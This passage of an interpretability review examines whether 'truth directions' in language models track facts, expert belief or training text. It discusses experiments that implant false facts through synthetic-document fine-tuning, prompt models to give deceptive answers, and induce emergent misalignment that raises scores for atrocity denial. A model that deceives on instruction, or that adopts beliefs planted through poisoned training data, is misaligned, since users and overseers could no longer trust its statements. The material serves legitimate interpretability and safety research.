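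A simpler explanation is that the model learned to contradict the question, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues point out. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Their third experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random and called it true. They then generated equations from four imaginary authors and trained a small transformer on them. Two authors used the "true" meaning at least 80% of the time, whatever the operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. A probe could predict whether the transformer's next answer would be "true",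 even for operators left out of the probe's training. Prediction was less reliable when each author was right about a different set of operators.

Only the researchers' choice makes 5 more correct than 1 here. The two pairs of authors mirror each other, so the probe would work equally well with the labels "true" and "false" swapped. The transformer has learned which authors agree with each other. A direction that researchers would call a truth direction can therefore come from agreement among authors alone.

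In a related version of the experiment with more authors, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to read the answers themselves. The probes found the "true" answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and the "false" one with 79 to 96% accuracy, whichever author the equation came from. The transformer apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that matches the author. Mallen and colleagues' models may do something similar for Alice and Bob.

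Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real text differs from this toy world. The transformer receives a label for each author, while a language model has to infer the author from the text. True answers in real text may also be simpler to model than false ones, which could lead a model to treat them differently.

Plain statements are also hard to explain under this hypothesis. "The city of Baghdad is in China" names no author and has the same style as the true statements in its set, so only the claim itself could indicate that the author is unreliable. To infer unreliability from the claim, a model must already represent the claim as wrong, or at least as one that reliable authors don't make.

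### Fifteen historical characters

The most detailed test of the speaker's belief is in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Thucydides, Machiavelli, Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

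Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote statements in eight categories:

| Category | True today? | Would the character accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-true | yes | yes |
| Era-believed | no | yes |
| Era-false | no | no |
| Era-disbelieved | yes | no |
| Modern-true | yes | no, or the character couldn't know |
| Modern-false | no | no, or the character couldn't know |
| Egregiously false | no | no |
| Time-independent | yes | yes |

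The most important comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false today and cover the same topics, so they differ mainly in whether the character would accept them. For example, the claim about the aether is era-believed for Darwin.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to the new ones. The mean scores on Llama were:

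- era-true: +0.41
- era-believed: −1.10
- era-false: −0.97

Chat formatting shifts all scores up or down, so only the differences between scores are informative. Era-believed statements, which are false but were once widely believed, scored 1.51 points below era-true ones and slightly below era-false ones, so past belief did not raise a false statement's score.

The researchers trained a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. By itself this is modest evidence, because ordinary cosine similarity can make related probes look unrelated. The second probe may also have learned to recognise outdated vocabulary, such as "aether" or "phlogiston", instead of what a character would accept. The mean scores are more convincing because they don't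 depend on cosine similarity or on what the second probe learned.

None of this yet tests the speaker's belief, which should affect the scores only when the model is playing a character. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore measured how the scores changed when they introduced one. They used four methods:

- a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that describes the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name
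- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- character training, which starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, teaches the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on self-descriptions in character

With the system prompt, Llama responded as the character in all of the test answers about its name, birthplace and occupation. It did so in 98.4% of them with fine-tuning, but in only about half with 32 biographical answers.

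With the system prompt, probe scores fell in every category, including obvious truths. In layer 30 of Llama, era-false statements fell by 1.88 points, era-true ones by 1.61 and era-believed ones by only 0.91, so playing a character lowered scores less for claims that the character would accept. Era-believed statements also gained on era-false ones with the other methods. In layer 56, the relative gain was 0.86 points with the system prompt, 0.46 with the biographical answers, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.56 with character training.

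The speaker influences the truth direction, but some of this influence has little to do with the particular character. In layer 30, the relative gain was 0.88 from 32 answers about the character's own life, 0.67 from a random mixture of answers about the other characters, and about 0.35 from neutral encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, however, only the character's own biography produced a gain.

The influence is also one-sided. A direction that represents the speaker's belief should lower the scores of truths the character would reject, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. With the system prompt, the biographical answers and fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant drop compared with truths the character would accept.

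To compare the deeper changes, they rescaled the scores so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then either challenged it or asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama, including a model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

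| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the first two rows, the false claims are ones that people of the era believed. The shift for emergent misalignment is measured on claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

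Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model's answers sound like Darwin's but has little effect on which statements the probe scores as true. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the era-true statements they had asserted, but only 14% of the era-believed ones. They often retracted a claim while staying in character.

Character training had a larger effect. It lowered the scores of truths that the character's era rejected relative to those it accepted, at least on a probe retrained for each model, and made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Old-fashioned topics don't seem to explain all of the shift towards the character's false beliefs, because 61% of it remained after the researchers removed the direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements. This is the study's best evidence that a truth direction can move towards a speaker's beliefs, but the shift required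 extensive retraining.

Emergent misalignment caused the largest shift, even though nobody had trained the model on history. Ordinary factual statements hardly moved (+0.01), so the change is specific to certain topics. Some of the statements that moved are more value judgements than facts, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader. A probe trained on cities and translations evidently responds to some claims that people reject on moral grounds. This fits the view that the direction represents what people accept at least as well as the view that it represents facts.

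Sturgeon and colleagues read the direction but didn't steer along it, so their experiments don't show whether it controls the answers of a model playing Darwin. They did find a correlation in fine-tuned models, which defended about 7% of era-believed claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above it. The direction may cause this difference, or something else, such as how plausible a claim sounds, may affect both the probe score and whether the model defends the claim.

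### Why expert consensus is so hard to rule out

Sturgeon and colleagues' results count against the view that the direction represents what the speaker believes or what people believed in the past, but not against the view that it represents expert consensus. The prompt for era-believed statements specifies claims that are "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus", so "false today" means "rejected by experts today". A direction that represents current expert opinion would therefore give the aether low scores, as the probe does.

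Other studies have the same limitation. Joshi and colleagues define text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept. Mallen and colleagues test probes on questions that are hard for the model, but explain that nobody can run the experiment on questions too hard for human experts, because there would be no reliable answers to compare with.

A change in expert opinion also wouldn't settle whether the direction represents what experts believe or facts about the world. A model trained only on text from 1882 would probably give a high score to the statement that the aether exists. That result would fit both views, because a model that learned about the world from those texts would make the same mistake as the experts.

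Arithmetic narrows the options a little. Mallen and colleagues' additions use numbers up to 9,999, and probably nobody has an opinion about most of these sums. Even experts don't hold a view on whether 7,342 + 1,988 = 9,330 until they work it out. Yet on Bob's hardest additions, mean-difference probes trained on Alice's easy ones recovered 87% of the difference between Bob and Alice. A record of opinions that people actually hold can't explain this result. The direction could still represent what a competent person would conclude after doing the sum, but in arithmetic that is the same as the correct answer.

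## The view that the direction represents what text asserts or makes likely

Almost no text contains the sum 7,342 + 1,988 = 9,330. Mallen and colleagues' results on hard additions therefore count against a direction that merely records sentences from the training data, just as they count against a record of people's opinions. But a language model learns about cities, ovens and people mainly from text, and the text reading covers three different claims about what a truth direction could represent:

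- **Word probability:** how likely the words of a statement are, given the words before them.
- **The present context:** whether the text that the model is currently reading supports the statement.
- **The training text:** whether the documents that the model learned from assert or imply the statement.

Under all three views, the direction should classify "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false, so evidence to distinguish between them has to come from other kinds of text.

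### Likely and unlikely endings

To test word probability, Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 passages labelled "likely" or "unlikely" instead of true or false. They had LLaMA-13B write up to 100 tokens without a prompt, then ended the "likely" passages with the token the model ranked first and the "unlikely" ones with the token it ranked 100th. One "likely" passage breaks off partway through an advertisement for a report on the knitwear market. An "unlikely" one is a programmer's question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together".

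They also measured how closely truth and probability go together in their true/false sets, using the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model still favours the associated word after "not". It ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although this makes the sentence false.

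As these correlations predict, probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages are accurate on plain translations but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where truth and probability diverge. Truth probes trained on both plain and negated statements classify both kinds accurately, so they can't be detecting only word probability.

The steering results were more mixed. The mean difference between likely and unlikely passages had NIEs of 0.70 for false translations and 0.54 for true ones in the 13B model, but 0.68 and only 0.27 in the 70B model. The 0.68 is higher than the 0.58 that Marks and Tegmark got in the same model with a direction from true and false statements about cities. A direction computed without truth labels can therefore make the model accept false translations about as well as some truth directions can. It is much worse at making the 70B model reject true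 translations, for which every mean-difference truth direction had an NIE of at least 0.89.

The choice of test statements may explain part of this. Marks and Tegmark measured all their NIEs on plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so probability accounts for about 90% of the variation in the labels (0.95² = 0.90). "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'chair'" is both true and probable, and the same sentence with "neighbor" is neither. If steering makes the model accept the second sentence, it could have raised the sentence's apparent truth or its apparent probability. This weakens the evidence from every direction in the experiment, including those derived from number comparisons.

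Negated translations would be a better test because most of the probable ones are false. If the model used word probability to label them, making a statement look more probable should push the answer towards FALSE. Making it look true should instead push the answer towards TRUE.

Marks and Tegmark suggest the correlation as a possible reason for the strong steering, but leave open why such a poor classifier steers so well. The size of the push may also matter. A mean difference is as long as the distance between the two averages, which can differ from set to set. In an invented example, a full push from false to true takes 2 units along the truth direction. The averages for likely and unlikely passages lie 10 units apart, and their difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the truth direction. Adding that difference still moves the activation 10 × 0.2 = 2 units towards "true", although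 as a classifier the same direction would mostly pick up things unrelated to truth. A direction could therefore steer well without representing truth or classifying statements accurately.

### What the present context supports

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth directions respond to the surrounding text. They gave models a school science question, one or more premises and a proposed answer. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. They labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt.

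The researchers used prompts without premises to compute a mean-difference direction in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, then applied it to prompts with premises. The table shows the average probability that the resulting probe gave to the proposed answers.

| Premises | Answers that the premises support | Answers that they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| called correct | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| called incorrect | 0.54 | 0.46 |

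New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the prompt, so the right answer is the same in both rows. Yet calling the premises incorrect moved both kinds of answer most of the way to 0.5. The direction must therefore respond to the current context as well as to what the model learned in training.

However, the probe's probabilities also shift when the premises are meaningless or irrelevant. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the probabilities moved 68% as much as with the real premises. Unrelated premises moved them 79% as much. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced both figures, but they stayed above 50%.

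A second set of prompts describes a picture that the model can't see, such as four children playing in water, and then adds a claim, such as that the children are wet. Only the description determines whether the claim is true. A mean-difference probe trained on prompts with descriptions gave supported claims an average probability of 0.86 when the prompt called the description correct, and 0.79 when it called the description incorrect. If the direction represented what the context asserts, the second figure should have been much lower. In this case the probe seems to respond to what the context mentions, whether or not the prompt calls it correct.

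Post-training may change this. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the version trained to follow instructions depended more than the base version on whether the prompt called a premise correct.

Schouten and colleagues also steered the 13B LLaMA-2 model, pushing the activations over a premise towards "false" and using the same direction to measure the effect on the answer that followed. Answers the premise supported became less probable, and answers it contradicted became more probable. If the model had simply carried the push forward to later tokens, both kinds of answer should have moved the same way, so the model must combine the premise's position along the direction with what the premise implies.

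This is one of the few experiments in which steering one statement changes the score of another, as editing a disc on the Othello board changes the legal moves. But the effect was much weaker than in Othello, and the largest change was about ten percentage points.

These results are compatible with other views besides the text view. A person reading a story also judges claims by what the story has established so far, and we don't conclude that the person has no beliefs about the world. But the results do rule out the view that the model uses a fixed list of facts regardless of the prompt.

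### Instructions to deceive

Researchers can also prompt a model for false answers without asserting anything false. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest instruction, a neutral one, and a deceptive one that told them to assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows what percentage of plain statements, on topics such as cities and inventors, each model labelled correctly.

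| Model | Told to be honest | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 |

Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow the deceptive instruction, but their figures show this only for the first two. Mistral-7B mostly kept giving correct answers.

Long and colleagues then studied those two models more closely, using probes that predict a model's instructed answer from its activations just before it responds. The probes worked well under all three instructions, and best in the middle layers or slightly later. They infer that the model keeps its information about the facts and, in later layers, reverses only its choice of word.

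The experiment can't support that inference. When the instruction is to deceive, the right prediction for a true statement is "False". A probe that predicts these answers perfectly is a truth probe with its labels swapped, so it would succeed whether the model's truth direction stayed the same or reversed with the answer. Distinguishing these cases requires finding a direction under the neutral instruction and applying it unchanged to deceptive prompts, but Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. They also read the last token before the response, where the activations can already contain the answer.

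They also compared honest, neutral and deceptive instructions using sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features. On statements about cities, the features in Llama-3.1-8B differed sharply between honest and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 15 of 32, and much less between honest and neutral ones. The deceptive instruction seems to alter the model's processing well before it chooses a word, which fits poorly with a reversal confined to the later layers. This result fits the near-chance accuracy that Ying and colleagues got with ordinary truth probes on a model told to pretend.

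### Training on documents that assert false facts

To test the claim about training text, researchers can change the text and leave the world as it is. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts in four groups:

| Group | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | nothing that contradicts it |
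| Before the cutoff | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science that contradicts it |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of tokens from ordinary web documents. They implanted one fact at a time unless they were testing something else.

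To see how the altered model represents the fact, they trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, and checked that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements. They then applied it to questions about the implanted fact, counting a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. The success rate was high for most kinds of fact, with the egregious ones as the main exception. Training on false documents therefore moves the real fact to the "false" side as well as adding a new "truth".

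The models also applied the false claims they had learned. After training on documents claiming that bakers commonly bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the real 350°F, a model used the higher figure when writing software for an oven. The researchers tested requests several steps removed from the claim as well, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Warning the model that it had just learned something false and telling it to answer from first principles only slightly reduced its agreement with the implanted facts.

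The researchers also put the false fact only in the prompt, choosing the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. Ordinary truth probes again classified most of these claims as true, but the models often dropped them when challenged. A claim's position along a truth direction is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will stick to it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) tried to close this gap by fine-tuning a model on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as learned knowledge. This method came close to training on each fact separately in some tests and fell short in others, and its results were still improving as the number of training facts grew.

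### Which false facts fail to take hold

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test with probes designed to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama-3.1-8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising artificial documents.

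These probes still identified most of the implanted false facts as false. They missed all the facts about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So for the less plausible facts, the activations contain information that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from ordinary truths, even when a standard truth probe classifies both as true.

These probes may detect something other than a record that the claim is false. When Slocum and colleagues broke one of them down into features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents use words of surprise more often than web text does, so the probe may partly detect claims that the model learned as surprising.

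The change can be uneven. After training on a false inverse cube law of gravity, a model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. In general, implanting worked better when the original model had assigned the false answer a higher probability. This prior probability explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the measures.

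Resistance to implausible facts fits both readings. The world reading can explain a model's resistance to an inverse cube law of gravity by the law's conflict with a large, connected record about planets, orbits and falling objects. The text reading can explain it by the amount of text that states or applies the correct law, which far exceeds the 20 million tokens of false physics.

Slocum and colleagues found that the source of the claims had no strong effect, which is harder to explain on either reading. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. They also put a note at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The note reduced agreement with the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model identified such documents as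 false when asked about them.

A document that opens with a note saying its contents are false hardly asserts them. If training text affects the model mainly through repetition, "what text asserts" overstates what the model picks up. But this evidence comes from the models' answers rather than probe scores, and after the opening note each document presents the claim as fact.

One change did prevent the model from adopting the false facts. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which the system prompt gave the false description, labelled it false and told the model to pretend that it was true. When they removed the system prompt after training, the model gave ordinary answers. Training a model on false text evidently has a different effect from training it to pretend that the text is true.

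### Four models, four described worlds

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truth probes on the altered model itself. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, a study from October 2026, instead found the direction before any false training and then left it alone. The researchers made copies of Qwen3-32B and trained each on documents describing one of four worlds. The worlds differ in why most people use AI assistants:

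- to help others
- to advance their own legitimate goals
- simply to get a task done
- to exploit or deceive others

The design controls for topic and style much better than most. All four sets come from the same 1,625 scenarios, and each document has a counterpart in the other three sets with the same task, setting and format. In one group of policy briefs, for example, researchers use an assistant to review literature. In one world they want to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, and in another they want to mislead funders. Each set has 12,358 training documents, and the team trained three models on each set.

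Kumar and colleagues used the method from *Truth is Universal* to extract a general truth direction from the original model, with plain and negated statements about cities and about Spanish translations. They applied this direction unchanged to the trained models, where it still separated ordinary true statements from false ones with a median AUC of 0.96.

Each model's scores along this direction were higher for the claims of its own world than for those of the other three. The same pattern appeared with nine more specific claims per world. At most one of the four descriptions can be true, because only one purpose can be predominant. In at least three of the four sets of models, the highest score therefore went to a false description.

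This is hard to explain if the direction represents facts about the world independently of the training text, because the people who use AI assistants were the same in every case and only the documents differed.

Word probability does not explain these results well either. When the researchers negated the claims, scores fell for claims from each model's own world and rose for claims from the other three, in all 12 cases they could test. If the direction only tracked familiar wording, a model trained on thousands of documents about exploitation should also have given a fairly high score to the claim that exploitation is *not* the main purpose.

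Kumar and colleagues compare the four worlds with each other, which doesn't establish that a model scored its own world's claims as high as plain facts about cities. They also read the direction without steering along it, so they don't show that it caused the models' answers. Those answers did change, even when only a small share of the training text was false. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

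### Misled minds also have beliefs about the world

Defenders of the world reading have a good reply, which is that a representation can come from text without being about text. A child who learns geography from a doctored atlas that puts Baghdad in China will have a false belief that comes entirely from the atlas. But the belief is still about Baghdad, and the child will expect to hear Chinese in its streets and will plan a journey there accordingly.

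The implanted facts fit this reply fairly well. Learning only that certain documents mention 450°F would not explain why a model sets an oven to that temperature. Training on pretence seems to produce something closer to knowledge of what a text claims, since the model can answer in line with the false description when instructed to and gives the real answer once the instruction is removed.

The view that the direction represents human belief can be defended in a similar way. A direction that tracked people's actual opinions should not have moved, because hardly anyone bakes cakes at 450°F. But the false documents also describe what bakers and experts accept, so a model that infers people's opinions from text would be misled about those too.

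This reply keeps the idea that the direction is about the world, but it gives up the idea that the direction marks what is true when the text is wrong. "True" then means something like "in agreement with the record that the model built from its training text and its prompt", and the direction is only as reliable as that record.

How the model builds the record remains in dispute. It might mostly tally how often text repeats a claim, in which case the text reading is close to right, or it might combine claims and use some to correct others, as a reader with beliefs about the world would. The models' insensitivity to sources and warnings suggests tallying. But models also use implanted facts in new tasks, and premises influence their conclusions, which suggests that parts of the record affect each other. Tallying also can't explain correct answers to sums that appear in almost no text. The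 egregious facts come closest to testing whether the record can outweigh a false source, but a model can reject an inverse cube law of gravity without working out the correct law, because ordinary text states that law outright.

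## What a flipped answer can and cannot prove

Flips are the best evidence that models use truth directions. Many researchers also take them as evidence that the directions represent truth, which requires a further assumption. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Statements labelled true separate from statements labelled false along a direction in the model's activations.
2. Adding this direction while the model reads a false statement makes it answer TRUE, and subtracting it while the model reads a true one makes it answer FALSE.
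3. So the model's answer depends on where its activations lie along the direction.
4. A direction that separates the labels and controls the answer is the model's representation of truth.
5. So the model represents whether statements are true, and uses this to answer.

Good evidence supports the first two premises, and the third follows from the second as long as steering does more than disrupt the model. The fourth premise is the weak one, and it usually goes unstated.

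A model computes many things between reading a statement and writing TRUE. Any of them that agrees with the labels and influences the answer would satisfy the first two premises. For plain statements, these could include whether people would agree with the statement, whether reliable sources assert it, and whether the right reply is "yes". A push that changes "people would agree" from no to yes should make the model answer TRUE to "The city of Chicago is in Canada", just as a push that changes "this is true" should.

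Where researchers steer can make some candidates less likely. Marks and Tegmark found their directions without asking the model for a judgement and steered at the end of the statement, so the directions probably represent more than "about to write TRUE". But this doesn't rule out "people would agree", which a model could work out as soon as the statement ends.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same gap for steering in general. Successful steering shows that a direction is a "control handle", a way to change the output. Calling the direction the model's representation of a concept is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model uses the direction in its own computation. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than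 the methods had established.

If truth and common belief agree on every statement in a set, more steering experiments on that set can't show whether steering changed the model's representation of truth or of common belief. Telling them apart requires statements on which the two differ.

### One word compared with a whole board

An Othello edit has to get much more of the model's output right than a truth edit does. In the experiments by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, a typical edit had to add or remove two or three particular moves in the model's predictions without changing the rest. The edits usually left no errors.

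Suppose, for simplicity, that an edit has *n* independent yes-or-no consequences. A push unrelated to the edited content would produce the right answer for all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten consequences but 1 in 2 for a single choice between TRUE and FALSE.

Testing more statements is of limited help. A push that only made the model favour TRUE would flip its answer on every false translation in Marks and Tegmark's set, and the reverse push would flip its answer on every true one. Hundreds of flips show that the push is reliable, but each flip tests only one consequence of the push, the model's TRUE or FALSE answer.

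Steering can change a one-word answer without changing much else. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) describes directions for concepts such as deserts and oceans. Steering Gemma and Llama models along these directions flipped answers from "no" to "yes" for 11 or 12 of 12 unrelated objects, on questions such as whether a piano is found in a desert. When the models wrote freely about such objects, the number of texts with keywords related to the concept rose by at most 2 out of 12. The steering was in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the next word, so the flips are weak evidence about what the model represents about pianos. Free writing is also a harder test, since the effect has to last for 128 tokens.

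The closest thing to an Othello edit in open text, Schouten and colleagues' steering of premises, had only a small effect on the conclusions.

### Controls for a steering experiment

A strong enough push in any direction can change an answer, especially one the model is unsure about, so researchers need to compare their direction with random ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, did this with an "unknown" direction, which separates trivia questions a model can answer from those it can't. They asked each question several times and divided the wrong answers into uncertain ones, which varied between attempts, and confident ones, which mostly stayed the same. The table shows how much more often the models declined to answer after steering, in percentage points.

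| Model | "Unknown" direction, uncertain errors | Random direction, uncertain errors | "Unknown" direction, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +9 | +4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +1 | +2 |

Most of the effect of steering on uncertain errors is specific to the truth direction, but in Qwen, steering in a random direction had almost a third as much effect. Steering barely changed confident errors. Whether an answer flips therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in it, and averaging over easy and hard questions can hide this.

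A comparison with a random direction is fair only if both pushes disturb the model equally. Equal length doesn't guarantee this, because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker instead measured the disturbance on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL(next-token probabilities without steering ‖ next-token probabilities with steering)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is 0 if they are identical. The researchers steered along each direction at several strengths, then estimated its effect at the strength where the KL divergence on Wikipedia sentences reached a small fixed value. Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule doesn't control for this divergence, so some of their pushes might have disturbed the model far more than others. The divergence is an imperfect measure, because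 two pushes can have the same effect on Wikipedia sentences but different effects on the task.

Researchers should also steer on topics they left out when finding the direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, although a direction that represents common belief would pass this test too.

Even with all these controls, a flip doesn't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that for small pushes the change in the output is approximately:

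change in output = α × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a matrix that describes how the output changes with each number in the activation. If another vector u has no effect on the output (J × u = 0), v and v + u steer equally well.

The problem is worse when the output is a single choice between TRUE and FALSE. For one statement, the log odds of TRUE over FALSE are a single number, so J has only one row. Suppose that row is (1, 0, 0) in an invented model whose activations have three numbers. The vectors (2, 0, 0), (2, 5, 0) and (2, −3, 7) then all raise the log odds by 2α, although they point in different directions. Activations in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 numbers, so by the same reasoning a vector can vary in 5,119 dimensions without changing its effect on the log odds. This may be why Yu and colleagues found several almost perpendicular directions that all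 flip a model's answers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their argument. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model along two truthfulness vectors: a mean difference and the main axis along which the activations vary. The steered texts got similar truthfulness scores, even though the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. Two sentiment vectors did equally well despite a cosine similarity of −0.54, and it is hard to see how pushes in largely opposite directions could both have worked.

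### Correct answers compared with random words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether steering affects correct answers more than it affects other words. Their test uses unfinished statements, such as "The city of Riga is in", instead of the answers TRUE and FALSE. They push the model's activations over the statement's last token towards "true" or "false" and record how each push changes the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random sequence of tokens of the same length.

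With invented numbers, the four changes might be:

| Ending | Push towards "true" | Push towards "false" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Random | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The result is the difference between the two differences, 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any effect the push has on all words equally. If both rows had a difference of 1.2, the result would be 0, however large the individual changes were.

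Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the test on 16 models with three sets of statements, for 48 combinations. They pushed by one or three standard deviations of each probe's scores, then divided the results by the unexplained variation to compare models. They call this figure the normalised interaction effect (NIE), but Marks and Tegmark use the same abbreviation for a different measure.

| Source of the direction | Effect, smaller push | Effect, larger push | Significant combinations, larger push |
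|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.07 | 0.16 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine (a standard linear probe) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 34 of 48 |
| Method from *Truth is Universal* | 0.33 | 0.41 | 40 of 48 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe | 0.35 | 0.44 | 41 of 48 |

The mean difference did worst here, although it usually beat trained probes in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Here the model chooses the end of a sentence, whereas Marks and Tegmark had it judge a finished one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steer before the statement is complete, when by their own account nothing is true or false yet, but they compute the mean difference from the ends of complete statements. And they scale each push to the probe's own scores instead of keeping the disturbance constant, so some directions may have been pushed harder than others.

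The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because the reported effect is an absolute value and differences of either sign can pass the significance test. A direction would therefore count as a success even if pushing towards "true" made the correct ending less likely.

Random tokens are also a weak comparison. A push that made every country name more likely would raise "Estonia" along with "Latvia", and would still pass the test because the random tokens would not rise with them. Ying and colleagues used a harder test, comparing the right answer with wrong answers of the same type, and found only tiny effects, which were slightly harmful for their general direction. Even if steering raised "Latvia" more than "Estonia", that would not show whether the direction represents the world, human belief or text, because "Latvia" is the true answer, the one people believe and the one text asserts.

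### The best probe is not the best push

The argument from flips treats "the direction" as one thing. In practice, researchers often use a trained probe to show that true and false statements separate, and the mean difference to produce flips. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether one direction can do both jobs well, by constructing a whole family of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

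Δμ is the mean difference. The matrix Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, including which components rise and fall together, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is the mean difference. When λ is small, w approaches a discriminant, a direction that corrects for variation within the groups to separate them as cleanly as possible.

The earlier example with obscure, middling and famous cities shows how this works. The mean difference was (2, 0), and within each group fame raised both numbers together, so every entry of Σ is 1. The formula then gives the direction (1 + λ, −1):

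| λ | Direction | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −1) | the trained probe, which cancels out fame |
| 1 | (2, −1) | a compromise |
| 10 | (11, −1) | almost the mean difference |

Sadeghi and Becker calculated 14 such directions for truthfulness in each of the same three models, using answers to TruthfulQA questions. They measured how well each direction separated true answers from false ones, and how much steering along it raised the true answer's log probability relative to the best false one. They compared all directions at the same disturbance K.

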